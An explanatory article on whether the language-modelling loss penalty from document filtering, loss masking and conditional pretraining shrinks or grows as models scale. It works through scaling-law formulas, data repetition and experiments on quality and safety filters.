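# Does the language-modelling cost of filtered and conditional pretraining shrink or grow with scale?

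## What the loss penalty is and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training, which adjusts the network's internal weights (its parameters) to better predict a very large body of text, mainly from the web. Web text includes insults, personal data and dangerous instructions, and a model that learns to predict them can also produce them. To prevent this, developers can change pretraining by deleting unwanted documents, keeping unwanted passages as context without training the model to predict them, or labelling those passages and training on everything.

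Filtered or conditional pretraining may leave a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. This is the loss penalty, and researchers disagree about whether it shrinks or grows as models get larger. They mostly test these methods on small models. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used models with 124 million parameters, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion. The largest models had already passed 500 billion parameters in 2022. Estimating the penalty at that size requires extrapolation, so the direction of the trend matters more than the size of any single measured gap.

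### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. Its error at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss is the average of these errors over held-out text, which the model did not train on. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and a lower loss is better.

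Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a loss of about 10.8 nats for random guessing with its tokeniser and 3.37 nats for its best model, which has one billion parameters and a perplexity of about 29.

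A loss gap of 0.02 nats raises perplexity by about 2% (e^0.02 ≈ 1.0202), whatever the starting point. A gap of 0.1 nats raises it by 10.5%.

### What each intervention does to the training objective

The invented sentence "The train was late, you stupid clown, so we walked" has ten tokens if we count each word as one token and ignore punctuation. In ordinary pretraining, it adds ten errors to the sum that training reduces, one for predicting each word from the words before it. Suppose a classifier flags "you stupid clown".

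**Document filtering** keeps or drops the whole document that contains the sentence. In the formula that Korbak and colleagues use, the objective is zero for any document whose average score falls below a threshold. If this document falls below it, all ten terms disappear, along with every other sentence in the document. If the rest of the document is inoffensive enough to lift the average above the threshold, all ten terms stay, including those for the insult. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text, their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical according to their finer token-level labels.

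**Loss masking** leaves seven terms in the sum. The errors on "you", "stupid" and "clown" drop out, so training never pushes the model towards producing those words. The word "so" keeps its term, and the model still predicts it from everything before it, including the insult. Leaving the insult in keeps the context coherent, but it also lets the model build some internal representation of the flagged words, as Rathi and Radford point out. They therefore tried a stricter variant that replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder and masks the loss there as well.

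**Conditional training** keeps all the text and inserts a control token before each segment (a sentence, or a line of code) to mark it as wanted or unwanted. The example sentence keeps its ten terms and gets the marker for unwanted text, and the model learns what kind of writing follows that marker. Korbak and colleagues include the control token in the sequence their objective covers, so the sentence now has eleven terms. When they generated text from the model, they put the marker for wanted text in front. Labelling segments worked much better for them than labelling whole documents. Metadata conditioning is a similar method that places neutral facts about a document, such as its web address, before the text.

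Any penalty may therefore have a different source in each method. Filtering removes text, masking uses computation on tokens the model does not learn from directly, and conditional training uses some of the model's capacity to distinguish two kinds of writing.

### Retained text and excluded text

Excluded text is the kind of text that the developer does not want the model to learn or imitate, and retained text is everything else. The loss penalty is only the extra loss on retained text, which a treated model should predict as well as an untreated one. Higher loss on excluded text is usually the aim. Conditional training complicates this because the model does learn the unwanted text, but is supposed to produce it only after the marker for unwanted text.

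Rathi and Radford measured the intended loss of medical knowledge separately from the unintended damage to other subjects. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and scored their models on three collections: PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv articles for biology, and articles from arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. They included biology as an early warning because it is the subject closest to medicine. They used another language model to remove medical documents from the non-medical collections, then stripped stray tokens from the texts. They report a 7,000-fold loss of compute efficiency at 1.8 billion parameters, but this figure is for medical text, so it measures how well the filtering worked rather than the penalty on other text.

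If the test set still contains the kind of text that training was meant to exclude, its average loss combines the intended effect of the exclusion with any unintended harm to performance on other text. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in a general web sample are of the excluded kind and that the loss on them rises by 0.5 nats. The average over the whole sample then rises by 0.01 nats, even if the model does no worse on the other 98%. A small penalty on unsorted web text may therefore come partly or wholly from the excluded text.

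Loss is also a biased measure of success on excluded text. Masking acts directly on the errors that loss measures, so loss can understate a masked model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford therefore added multiple-choice and free-response questions.

### How loss falls with scale

To talk about a penalty that changes with size, one needs a description of how loss changes with size when nobody intervenes. The usual one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

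L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Together the two terms are the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or more data can remove.

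Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These numbers turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off the colours of a published plot and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflated the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. Their version is

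L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these values, doubling the parameters reduces the model-size term by about 21% and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by about 22%, while E stays constant.

Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly C = 6ND, so with a fixed budget a larger model must read fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training uses the split between N and D that gives the lowest loss for the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and a similar compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)),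 so it stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal. Under the refit, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers this ratio by only about 16%.

The formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but it predicts runs far beyond them less accurately. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

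### Three ways to state a penalty

The simplest measure of the loss penalty is the treated model's loss minus the untreated model's, in nats. The perplexity ratio is the exponential of that difference, so the two always move in the same direction. The difference in perplexity points, however, also depends on how high the loss is. A gap of 0.02 nats is 1.1 points of perplexity when the loss is 4 and 0.15 points when the loss is 2, so a table of raw perplexities can show the gap closing while the ratio stays the same.

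The equal-loss compute ratio expresses the same shortfall in computation. It is the compute that went into the treated model, divided by the compute that an untreated model would need to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1.2 means that about a sixth of the treated model's compute bought nothing. Rathi and Radford estimate it by training a series of untreated models, drawing their loss against compute on logarithmic scales, and reading off where that line passes through the treated model's loss. (The formula in their appendix has the fraction the other way up, with the untreated model's compute on top.)

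This measure can contradict the loss difference. The curve of loss against compute flattens as models grow, so each further hundredth of a nat costs more compute than the last. The table puts invented penalties into the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, at 20 tokens per parameter:

| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the untreated model | 2.53 | 1.97 |
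| Reducible part of that loss | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Assumed loss difference | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity ratio | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Equal-loss compute ratio | about 1.2 | about 1.4 |

The loss difference halves, but the share of compute wasted roughly doubles. Conversely, an intervention that wasted a seventh of the compute at both sizes would show a loss difference of 0.02 nats in the smaller model and just over 0.004 nats in the larger, so someone who looked only at the loss curves would conclude that the problem was going away.

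The better measure depends on the purpose. Loss matters to someone using the finished model, while compute may matter more to a developer deciding whether to use an intervention. But the compute ratio is less reliable when it requires extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard formula to each of four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Ratios interpolated between models that researchers have actually trained are much less affected by this problem.

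### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A penalty is the difference in loss between two models, so the two should match in everything except the intervention, including the number of parameters, the number of tokens processed, the test text and the prefix before that text. They should also have the same schedule for the learning rate (the size of the training steps, which shrinks over a run). Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when the schedule was more than 25% too long for the run, so a model with the intervention that is halfway through its run should not be compared with a finished model without it.

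The prefix matters most for labelled training. A model trained with control tokens may score better when the test text starts with one, because that matches its training data. But a label can also carry information about the text that follows, which lowers the loss even if the model is no better. The section on metadata conditioning discusses this further. The control tokens themselves should be excluded from the average loss, since otherwise the two models are not predicting the same thing.

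Holding the number of tokens fixed is difficult because an intervention removes some, and studies differ in what they do about it. Much depends on whether compute or text runs out first, a contrast drawn in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). In compute-limited training, fresh text is plentiful, so a developer who filters out 5% of the documents can replace them and the model still reads D new tokens. The scaling formula belongs to this setting because Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that a model sees each token about once. In data-limited training, extra compute allows only more passes over the same tokens, so each deleted document leaves less text to train on.

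How much that hurts depends on what repetition is worth. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out. They replace D in the formula with an effective number of tokens,

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* a constant that they put at about 15. Four passes over a text are then worth about 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, sixteen passes about 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16. In one of their tests a model of 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss ended only 0.5% above that of a model which read 178 billion different ones.

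Later work is less favourable to repeating text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that the earlier formula cannot represent a loss that rises again through overfitting, and that larger models overfit faster on repeated text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the advice to make up to four passes over the data holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained near the compute-optimal number of tokens, and that the advisable number falls for larger models and longer training. If that is right, a small experiment can repeat its filtered text with almost no increase in loss, but a large one cannot.

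Korbak and colleagues discarded the worst-scoring documents and made several passes over the rest until the model had processed the full 3.32 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues instead accepted the smaller dataset and looked for the lowest loss that any model size and number of passes could reach. Their filters select for quality, not safety, but their results show how much the outcome can depend on how the comparison is set up. On a pool of 670 million tokens, the smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the whole pool. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool, provided that they were trained for long enough. With fewer training steps, these larger models would have done better on a filtered version.

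Loss masking does not replace or repeat any tokens, so if a classifier flags 10% of them, a model that processes 100 billion tokens gets a training signal from 90 billion. If the masked model and the baseline process the same number of tokens, the measured penalty includes the effect of this shortfall. A researcher could remove that effect by matching the number of tokens each model trains on, but the masked model would then have to process about 11% more text, which takes more compute.

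## The case that the penalty shrinks with scale

There are three reasons to think the penalty is smaller for larger training runs. The first concerns how much text a filter removes, the second how easily a developer can replace that text, and the third how much of a model's capacity goes to unwanted text that the developer keeps.

### Lost quantity

Suppose that a filter removes a fraction f of the training tokens and nothing replaces them. If the deleted tokens were worth as much as the others, the filtered model is the same as an ordinary model trained on (1 − f)D tokens. Under the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, its loss is

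E + A/N^α + B/((1 − f)D)^β

The untreated model's loss is the same expression with D in place of (1 − f)D. Subtracting it cancels E and the parameter term, which leaves

penalty = (B/D^β) · ((1 − f)^(−β) − 1)

The second factor contains neither N nor D. With f = 0.1 and the published β of 0.28, it equals 0.030, so the penalty is 3% of the data term at any run length. The data term falls from 0.89 nats at 3.3 billion tokens, about the length of Korbak and colleagues' runs, to 0.18 nats at 1 trillion. The penalty therefore falls from 0.027 nats to 0.005.

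Other fits of the same formula give similar results. The last row of the table uses constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to 54 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages.

| Source of the constants | B | β | Penalty at 3.3 billion tokens (nats) | Penalty at 1 trillion tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.027 | 0.0054 |
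| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, for C4 | 1488 | 0.353 | 0.025 | 0.0033 |

The values of B differ by a factor of five, but a higher B comes with a higher β, and the two largely offset each other at these token counts. Besiroglu and colleagues give B a standard error of 1,293, so it is poorly determined on its own. Both token counts lie somewhat outside the range of the original runs, which used 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

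Because N cancels, training a larger model on the same number of tokens leaves the penalty unchanged, and only more tokens reduce it. With ten times the compute, compute-optimal training uses about 3.2 times as many tokens, which lowers the penalty by about a third under the refit.

The extra data needed to offset the loss from filtering stays a constant fraction of the dataset at any scale. To match the untreated model, the developer needs D tokens after filtering, and so must start with D/(1 − f). For f = 0.1 that is 11% more text, or about 0.37 billion extra tokens for the shorter run and 111 billion for the longer one. If a model instead processes all D tokens but learns from only 90% of them, its equal-loss compute ratio also stays at about 1.11. The lost-quantity argument therefore supports a shrinking penalty in nats, but not a shrinking share of wasted data or compute.

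### Replacing the lost text

When compute is what limits training, the developer can replace filtered text with more text. Mohri and colleagues sampled from a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, so a developer who removed a tenth of the text from a 1-trillion-token run could replace it many times over. If the new text is of the same kind as the old, there is no penalty from lost quantity.

The developer can also fill the gap left by a 10% cut by showing the model only a ninth of the remaining text a second time. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the refilled run is as good as training on 99.96% of the original data. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the remaining penalty at 3.3 billion tokens is below 0.0001 nats, compared with 0.027 nats if the gap is not filled.

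Their experiments support the formula for small numbers of passes. They trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, with varying amounts of repetition, and scored them on 19 language tasks. Up to about four passes, the scores did not differ significantly from those of models trained on fresh text, but with more passes they began to fall. Computer code could also substitute for text, making up half of the training data without lowering the scores.

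Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes, and compared each repeated run with models of the same size that had seen every token once. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Even at 0.87, filling a 10% gap in the data with repeated tokens leaves a shortfall of 1.3%, which raises the loss by about 0.003 nats at 3.3 billion tokens. Later passes were worth less, especially when the model had little text for its size. With 5 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens had lost all their value by eight passes, while with 300 they kept about 0.65 of it.

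This work also helps to explain why studies disagree about larger models. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with fresh text, depends almost entirely on one quantity:

z = (passes after the first) × (parameters) / (unique tokens)

The extra loss is roughly proportional to z, a ratio that *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* also uses in the simplest version of its overfitting term. If the model grows while the unique text stays the same, z rises. In that case, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. If the unique text grows in proportion to the model, z stays constant and the best number of passes barely changes. The warning that large models cannot repeat text as freely as small ones therefore applies when the supply of unique text does not keep up with model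 size.

Chai and Xiong found that, at the same overall counts, loss was higher when the repeats fell on fewer samples. A developer who repeats text to fill a gap would therefore do better to repeat many documents once than a few documents many times.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how low the loss can go when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. With 200 million tokens and the usual training settings, too many passes over the text raised the loss, and so did too many parameters. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter one. They corrected this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The best value for their largest models was about 3.2, compared with the usual 0.1. When they also retuned the learning rates and numbers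 of passes, loss fell steadily as the models grew.

They estimated that very large models trained this way would reach a loss of 3.43, against 3.75 for the best model with the usual settings. They would expect the same improvement from 2.29 times as much text. Combining several independently trained models lowered the estimated loss to 3.17, equivalent to using 5.17 times as much text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports a consistent result, with an increase in weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cutting its overfitting coefficient by about 70%.

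These gains are far larger than the harm from losing a tenth of the data, but they do not cancel the penalty, because an untreated model can use the same settings. They still help because they let a large model reuse its filtered text without the rise in loss that repetition would otherwise cause. Kim and colleagues predict that the gains will persist with more text, based on only four dataset sizes of up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their curves also fall more slowly with data than those in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24. Under those curves, the penalty for not replacing the removed text would still shrink in larger runs, but more gradually.

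### Spare capacity

Conditional training deletes nothing, so there is no gap to fill. Its possible cost is the capacity that the unwanted text takes up.

The parameter term of the scaling formula gives a rough idea of how the penalty might change with scale. If the unwanted text takes up 10 million parameters, a model of 124 million parameters is only as good on ordinary text as one of 114 million, which raises its loss by 0.022 nats under the refit. For a model of 70 billion, losing the same 10 million parameters raises the loss by less than 0.00001 nats. A larger model would probably learn the unwanted text in more detail, so assuming a fixed amount may understate the penalty. But even if the text always takes up 8% of the parameters, as it does in the smaller model, the penalty at 70 billion is only about 0.002 nats.

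Mohri and colleagues prove a stronger result for a very simple model: beyond a certain size, the cost is exactly zero. Their model predicts a list of numbers y from another list x. The data come from k different tasks, which can stand for different kinds of text. In task i, the correct output is

y = u_i (v_i · x) + noise

so the task looks for one pattern, v_i, in the input and responds with one pattern, u_i, in the output. The tasks use inputs that do not overlap, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to. The model is linear and has rank r, which means that it must squeeze each input into r numbers and build its prediction from those alone. Rank is the measure of capacity here.

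All the tasks together form one large matrix, weighted by how often each task occurs and how its inputs vary. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure the strength of the separate patterns that the model has to reproduce. The proposition states that the lowest possible average squared error for a model of rank r is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + noise

The best model of rank r captures the r strongest patterns, and each pattern left out adds its squared strength, or singular value, to the error. If the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, a rank-one model has an excess error of 2² + 1² = 5. At rank two the excess is 1, and at rank three it is 0. Beyond that, more capacity doesn't reduce the error, and fitting one task no longer worsens the fit to another.

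Suppose the singular values 3 and 1 belong to ordinary text and 2 belongs to unwanted text. At rank one there is no penalty, because a model trained only on ordinary text and a model trained on everything both cover only the strongest pattern. At rank two, the first model covers both ordinary patterns, but the second covers 3 and 2, so its error on ordinary text is higher by 1. At rank three, the second model covers all three patterns and the penalty disappears. The proposition guarantees that the penalty eventually vanishes, but the penalty can grow before it does. An experiment that stopped at rank two would wrongly suggest that the penalty grows with scale.

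The result also depends on conditions that language only partly meets. The model is linear, and the proposition assumes unlimited data and squared error instead of the loss used for language models. Nobody knows how many separate patterns language contains, so we can't say which real model corresponds to rank three. The assumption that inputs don't overlap matters most for conditional training, because the control token provides much of that separation. Without a label, the model may have to guess the kind of text from the first few words, and extra capacity can't supply the missing information.

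Mohri and colleagues use the proposition to explain why large models did best on unfiltered web text in their experiments. The capacity argument is therefore a reason to keep unwanted text rather than delete it.

### What the arguments assume

The lost-quantity calculation treats the deleted text as a random sample of the whole, but a filter selects text by its content. If the deleted text contributed little to predicting the rest, the true penalty is smaller than calculated. If it was the main source on a subject that also appears in the retained text, the penalty on that subject may be much larger.

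A second simple model from Mohri and colleagues shows how that could happen. It predicts the next word by a vote among the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the current text. Suppose that 80% of the weight supports the correct word, and that a filter keeps 90% of the examples with a wrong word but only 45% of those with the correct one. The correct word's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and the loss at that point rises by 0.18 nats. This result does not depend on the number of training examples, so adding more text does not reduce the penalty if the filter keeps the same proportions of it. Real models can also learn from less similar text, which may reduce the penalty.

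The replacement argument also holds only if the supply of text grows with the model. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Developers who also select for quality have much less text to use. Mohri and colleagues describe one heavily filtered dataset that keeps about 1% of its source. Its 3.8 trillion tokens are too few for compute-optimal training of a trillion-parameter model, even with repetition.

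The trend can reverse once models have to repeat text. A model that makes four passes over all the available text would need 4.4 passes to process the same number of tokens if a filter removed a tenth of the text. By Chai and Xiong's formula, the extra loss from repetition would then rise by about 30%. Doubling the model's size without adding text would slightly more than double that increase. The formula comes from models of at most 361 million parameters with one set of training settings, and stronger weight decay might reduce the effect.

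## The case that the penalty grows with scale

If a filter removes text that teaches a model something the remaining text does not, training on more of the remaining text cannot fully close the gap with a model trained on unfiltered data. Several experiments on web data suggest that larger models do better with less filtering. Almost all of them test quality filters, so applying their results to safety filters requires a separate argument.

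### A gap that never closes

Suppose a filtered model's loss is 2 nats higher on one in every 200 tokens of the retained text because it was not trained on the excluded text. Its average loss is then 0.01 nats higher, however long it trains. In the scaling formula, the filter has raised E, the lowest loss the model can reach.

The gap stays the same in nats, but its cost in compute rises. Let R be the untreated model's reducible loss, and suppose that it falls with training compute C as C^(−0.15). A filtered model trained with compute C does only as well as an untreated model whose reducible loss is R + 0.01. The equal-loss compute ratio is therefore

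(1 + 0.01/R)^(1/0.15)

When R is 1.0, the ratio is 1.07, so the filtered model needs about 7% more compute to match the untreated model. When R is 0.2, the ratio is 1.38, so it needs close to 40% more. Lowering R from 1.0 to 0.2 takes about 46,000 times as much compute, so a developer who measured the 7% penalty in a small model would have little warning of the 40% one. If R fell to 0.01, the filtered model could not catch up with any amount of compute, because the lowest loss it can reach would be as high as the untreated model's loss.

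The exponent of 0.15 is close to the 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants imply for compute-optimal training, using αβ/(α + β). Besiroglu and colleagues' refit implies 0.178, which lowers the two compute penalties to about 6% and 31%. With either exponent, the ratio depends only on the gap divided by the reducible loss, R, so the share of wasted compute stays constant only if the gap shrinks in proportion to R.

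The gap can also grow in nats. A small model may fail to learn rare facts even when its training data contain them, so removing them doesn't raise its loss. A larger model learns them from unfiltered data but can't from filtered data, so the gap rises from near zero towards its ceiling.

### Raw web text against five filters

The strongest experimental support comes from Mohri and colleagues. They used models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters to compare raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with filtered versions of the same text. They drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and tried five filters on the smallest pool.

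| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three filters and other similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
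| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text after removing duplicates and selecting with a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The reported loss is an average over three test collections: cleaned English web pages, educational web pages, and synthetic texts written by a language model. All three resemble the text the filters keep far more than the text they discard, so the average is close to a loss on retained text. A model trained on the raw pool therefore gains little from its ability to predict spam.

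The 15-million-parameter model did better with most of the filtered versions than with the raw pool, and showed no sign of a reversal even after 100 billion training tokens. From 330 million parameters upwards, the larger the model, the fewer training steps it took for the raw pool to give better results. The loss penalty of these filters is therefore negative at small scale, meaning that filtering helps, and positive in larger models. The English filter removes nearly three quarters of the text, presumably much of it in other languages, yet large models predicted even English better when trained with that text included.

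The filtered versions contain much less text than the raw pool, so these results combine the effect of filtering with the effect of having less data. In the training time it takes to read the raw pool once, a model reads the RefinedWeb version nearly eight times. Mohri and colleagues partly tested for this by enlarging the DCLM-Baseline dataset to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version contains. Models trained on the raw pool still did better when they were large enough and trained for long enough. But 100 million tokens is only about a seventh of the pool, so the advantage could still come from the amount of text rather than from anything special in the discarded text.

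The training settings may also favour the raw pool. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay only between 0.1 and 0.5, well below the value that worked best for Kim and colleagues' largest models. Stronger weight decay would mainly have helped the models that repeated filtered text. With it, the raw pool might have needed a larger model or more training to outperform the filtered text.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger pools, using only the RefinedWeb filter. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool before raw text outperformed filtered text, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten over the pool of 10 billion. That is roughly 0.7 billion, 6 billion and 100 billion training tokens, so a pool 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text outperformed filtered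 text on the smallest pool, but they predict that it never would on the largest.

Filtering therefore becomes less attractive as models gain parameters and more attractive as the supply of text grows. A developer who scales up both can't tell from model size alone whether the penalty will grow or shrink.

### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool to find out how much bad text a model can tolerate. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters each and strung them together into documents that carry no information about English. For the second, they took web documents from outside the pool and put the words in random order.

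The smallest model did worse with any amount of junk, whether random strings or shuffled documents. In larger models, the harm from random strings shrank towards zero, and a 20% addition helped slightly. Shuffled documents helped more. At 330 million parameters, models trained on all but one of the shuffled mixtures overtook the model trained on the clean pool after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the mixture with the most shuffled text, eight times as much as ordinary text, and the loss of the model trained on it was still falling when training ended.

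Shuffling destroys grammar but keeps the words of each document together. A model trained on a jumble containing both "France" and "Paris" can still learn that they are related. If even shuffled text improves predictions of ordinary English, then removing almost any natural text could worsen a large model's predictions, at least when there is no fresh text to replace it.

Part of the harm remained. Mohri and colleagues measured the loss of a 330-million-parameter model, trained with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text, on the opening tokens of ordinary documents. Its advantage disappeared on the first token, because no earlier text indicated whether the document was shuffled. The researchers do not expect larger models to do better.

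### The projection to 10^30 FLOP

Nobody has trained on all 240 trillion tokens of the Common Crawl collection that Mohri and colleagues sampled from, so they estimated how much compute it would take for training on the whole collection to beat training on its RefinedWeb portion. For each model size and pool size, they looked for the crossing point, the number of training tokens at which the raw pool's loss falls below the best loss that the filtered text gives at any length of training. When a run ended before this point, they extended its loss curve with a power law. They then fitted a quadratic curve to the crossing points for each model size, with both pool size and training tokens on logarithmic scales.

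Because these curves don't determine how long to train a model of a given size, Mohri and colleagues tried two rules: 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4, and four passes over the pool. Each rule gives one pool size and one amount of compute for each model size. They fit a power law to these points and extend it to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which gives about 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP) under both rules. They estimate that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

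Both fits have R² above 0.99, but each has at most five points because the study used five model sizes. The full collection is 24,000 times as large as the biggest pool in the experiments. The one-billion-parameter model's crossing point on that pool is at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the projection extends to more than a billion times that compute.

The two rules agree even though they would lead to very different training runs. At 10^30 FLOP, using 600 tokens per parameter means training a model of about 17 trillion parameters on the whole collection about 40 times, while limiting training to four passes means a model of about 170 trillion parameters.

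Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to matter when compute is the bottleneck. They tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and note that other designs may be less stable on raw text. Synthetic training data could also push the crossing point further out by adding to the good text available for the filtered model. If low-quality text helps mainly by discouraging memorisation, synthetic text might be better.

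### How much to filter at each compute budget

A weaker version of this claim is that the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found this in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They applied the filter used to build LAION, a public dataset, to 128 million image-caption pairs, keeping the 10% whose image and caption matched best.

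After training on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filtered model led the unfiltered one by 7.5 percentage points in average accuracy on 18 tasks. After about 450 million samples, when the filtered model had seen each pair about 35 times, the unfiltered model was ahead. With two other ways of ranking the pairs, the best share to keep rose from the top 10% at 32 million samples to the top 30% at 640 million.

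Goyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to repetition. In their formula, a sample's value falls by a constant factor with each pass. They estimate that the best tenth of the data is worth less after four passes than the fourth-best tenth is on the first pass. Their result therefore applies to data-limited training, and they warn that a larger pool could delay the reversal considerably, because CLIP learns by comparing pairs with one another and ten times as many pairs offer a hundred times as many comparisons.

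Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found a similar trend in language models trained without repeating data. They ranked the web documents in Nemotron-CC, a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, by their resemblance to questions from benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). They then trained 53 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, on each of the top 3%, the top 10%, the top 30% and the full collection. Even the top 3% contains about 190 billion tokens, enough for their longest run in this series, which used 152 billion.

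The strictest filter gave the best accuracy at low compute, and looser ones overtook it as compute grew. They summarise the best percentage to keep as

F = 4 × 10^(−5) · C^0.25

With ten times the compute, a developer should keep about 1.8 times as much text. The best share to keep rises from about 3% at 10^20 FLOP to about 30% at 10^23, although the 10^23 figure is an extrapolation, since the largest models in the fit used only 6 × 10^21 FLOP. On a second collection, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best share grew more slowly with compute (an exponent of 0.14) and was only about 10% at 10^23 FLOP.

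If both curves continued, no filtering would be the best choice at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the first and about 10^30 on the second. That resembles the estimate from Mohri and colleagues, but the results for the two web collections differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, so the match is weak evidence. Mizrahi and colleagues caution that the power law may fail as the share approaches 100%.

They also trained larger models and measured the narrowing lead directly, without extrapolation. With 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, keeping the top 10% of Nemotron-CC gave an average accuracy of 64.6%, against 59.5% with no filter. With ten times as many tokens, the scores were 67.5% and 64.9%, so the lead fell from 5.1 points to 2.6. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, it fell from 6.3 to 3.2. Filtering was still clearly ahead in the longest runs. Accuracy also gets harder to improve as scores rise,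 so a smaller lead in points need not mean a smaller saving in compute.

Model size seems to matter more than length of training. When Mizrahi and colleagues trained a model of fixed size, 6.6 billion parameters, on more tokens (D), the best share grew only as D^0.13. Compute-optimal training increases parameters and tokens together, each roughly as the square root of compute, so the extra tokens would account for only about a quarter of the exponent of 0.25, and the larger model would account for the rest. This fits the idea that small models lack the capacity to benefit from varied text.

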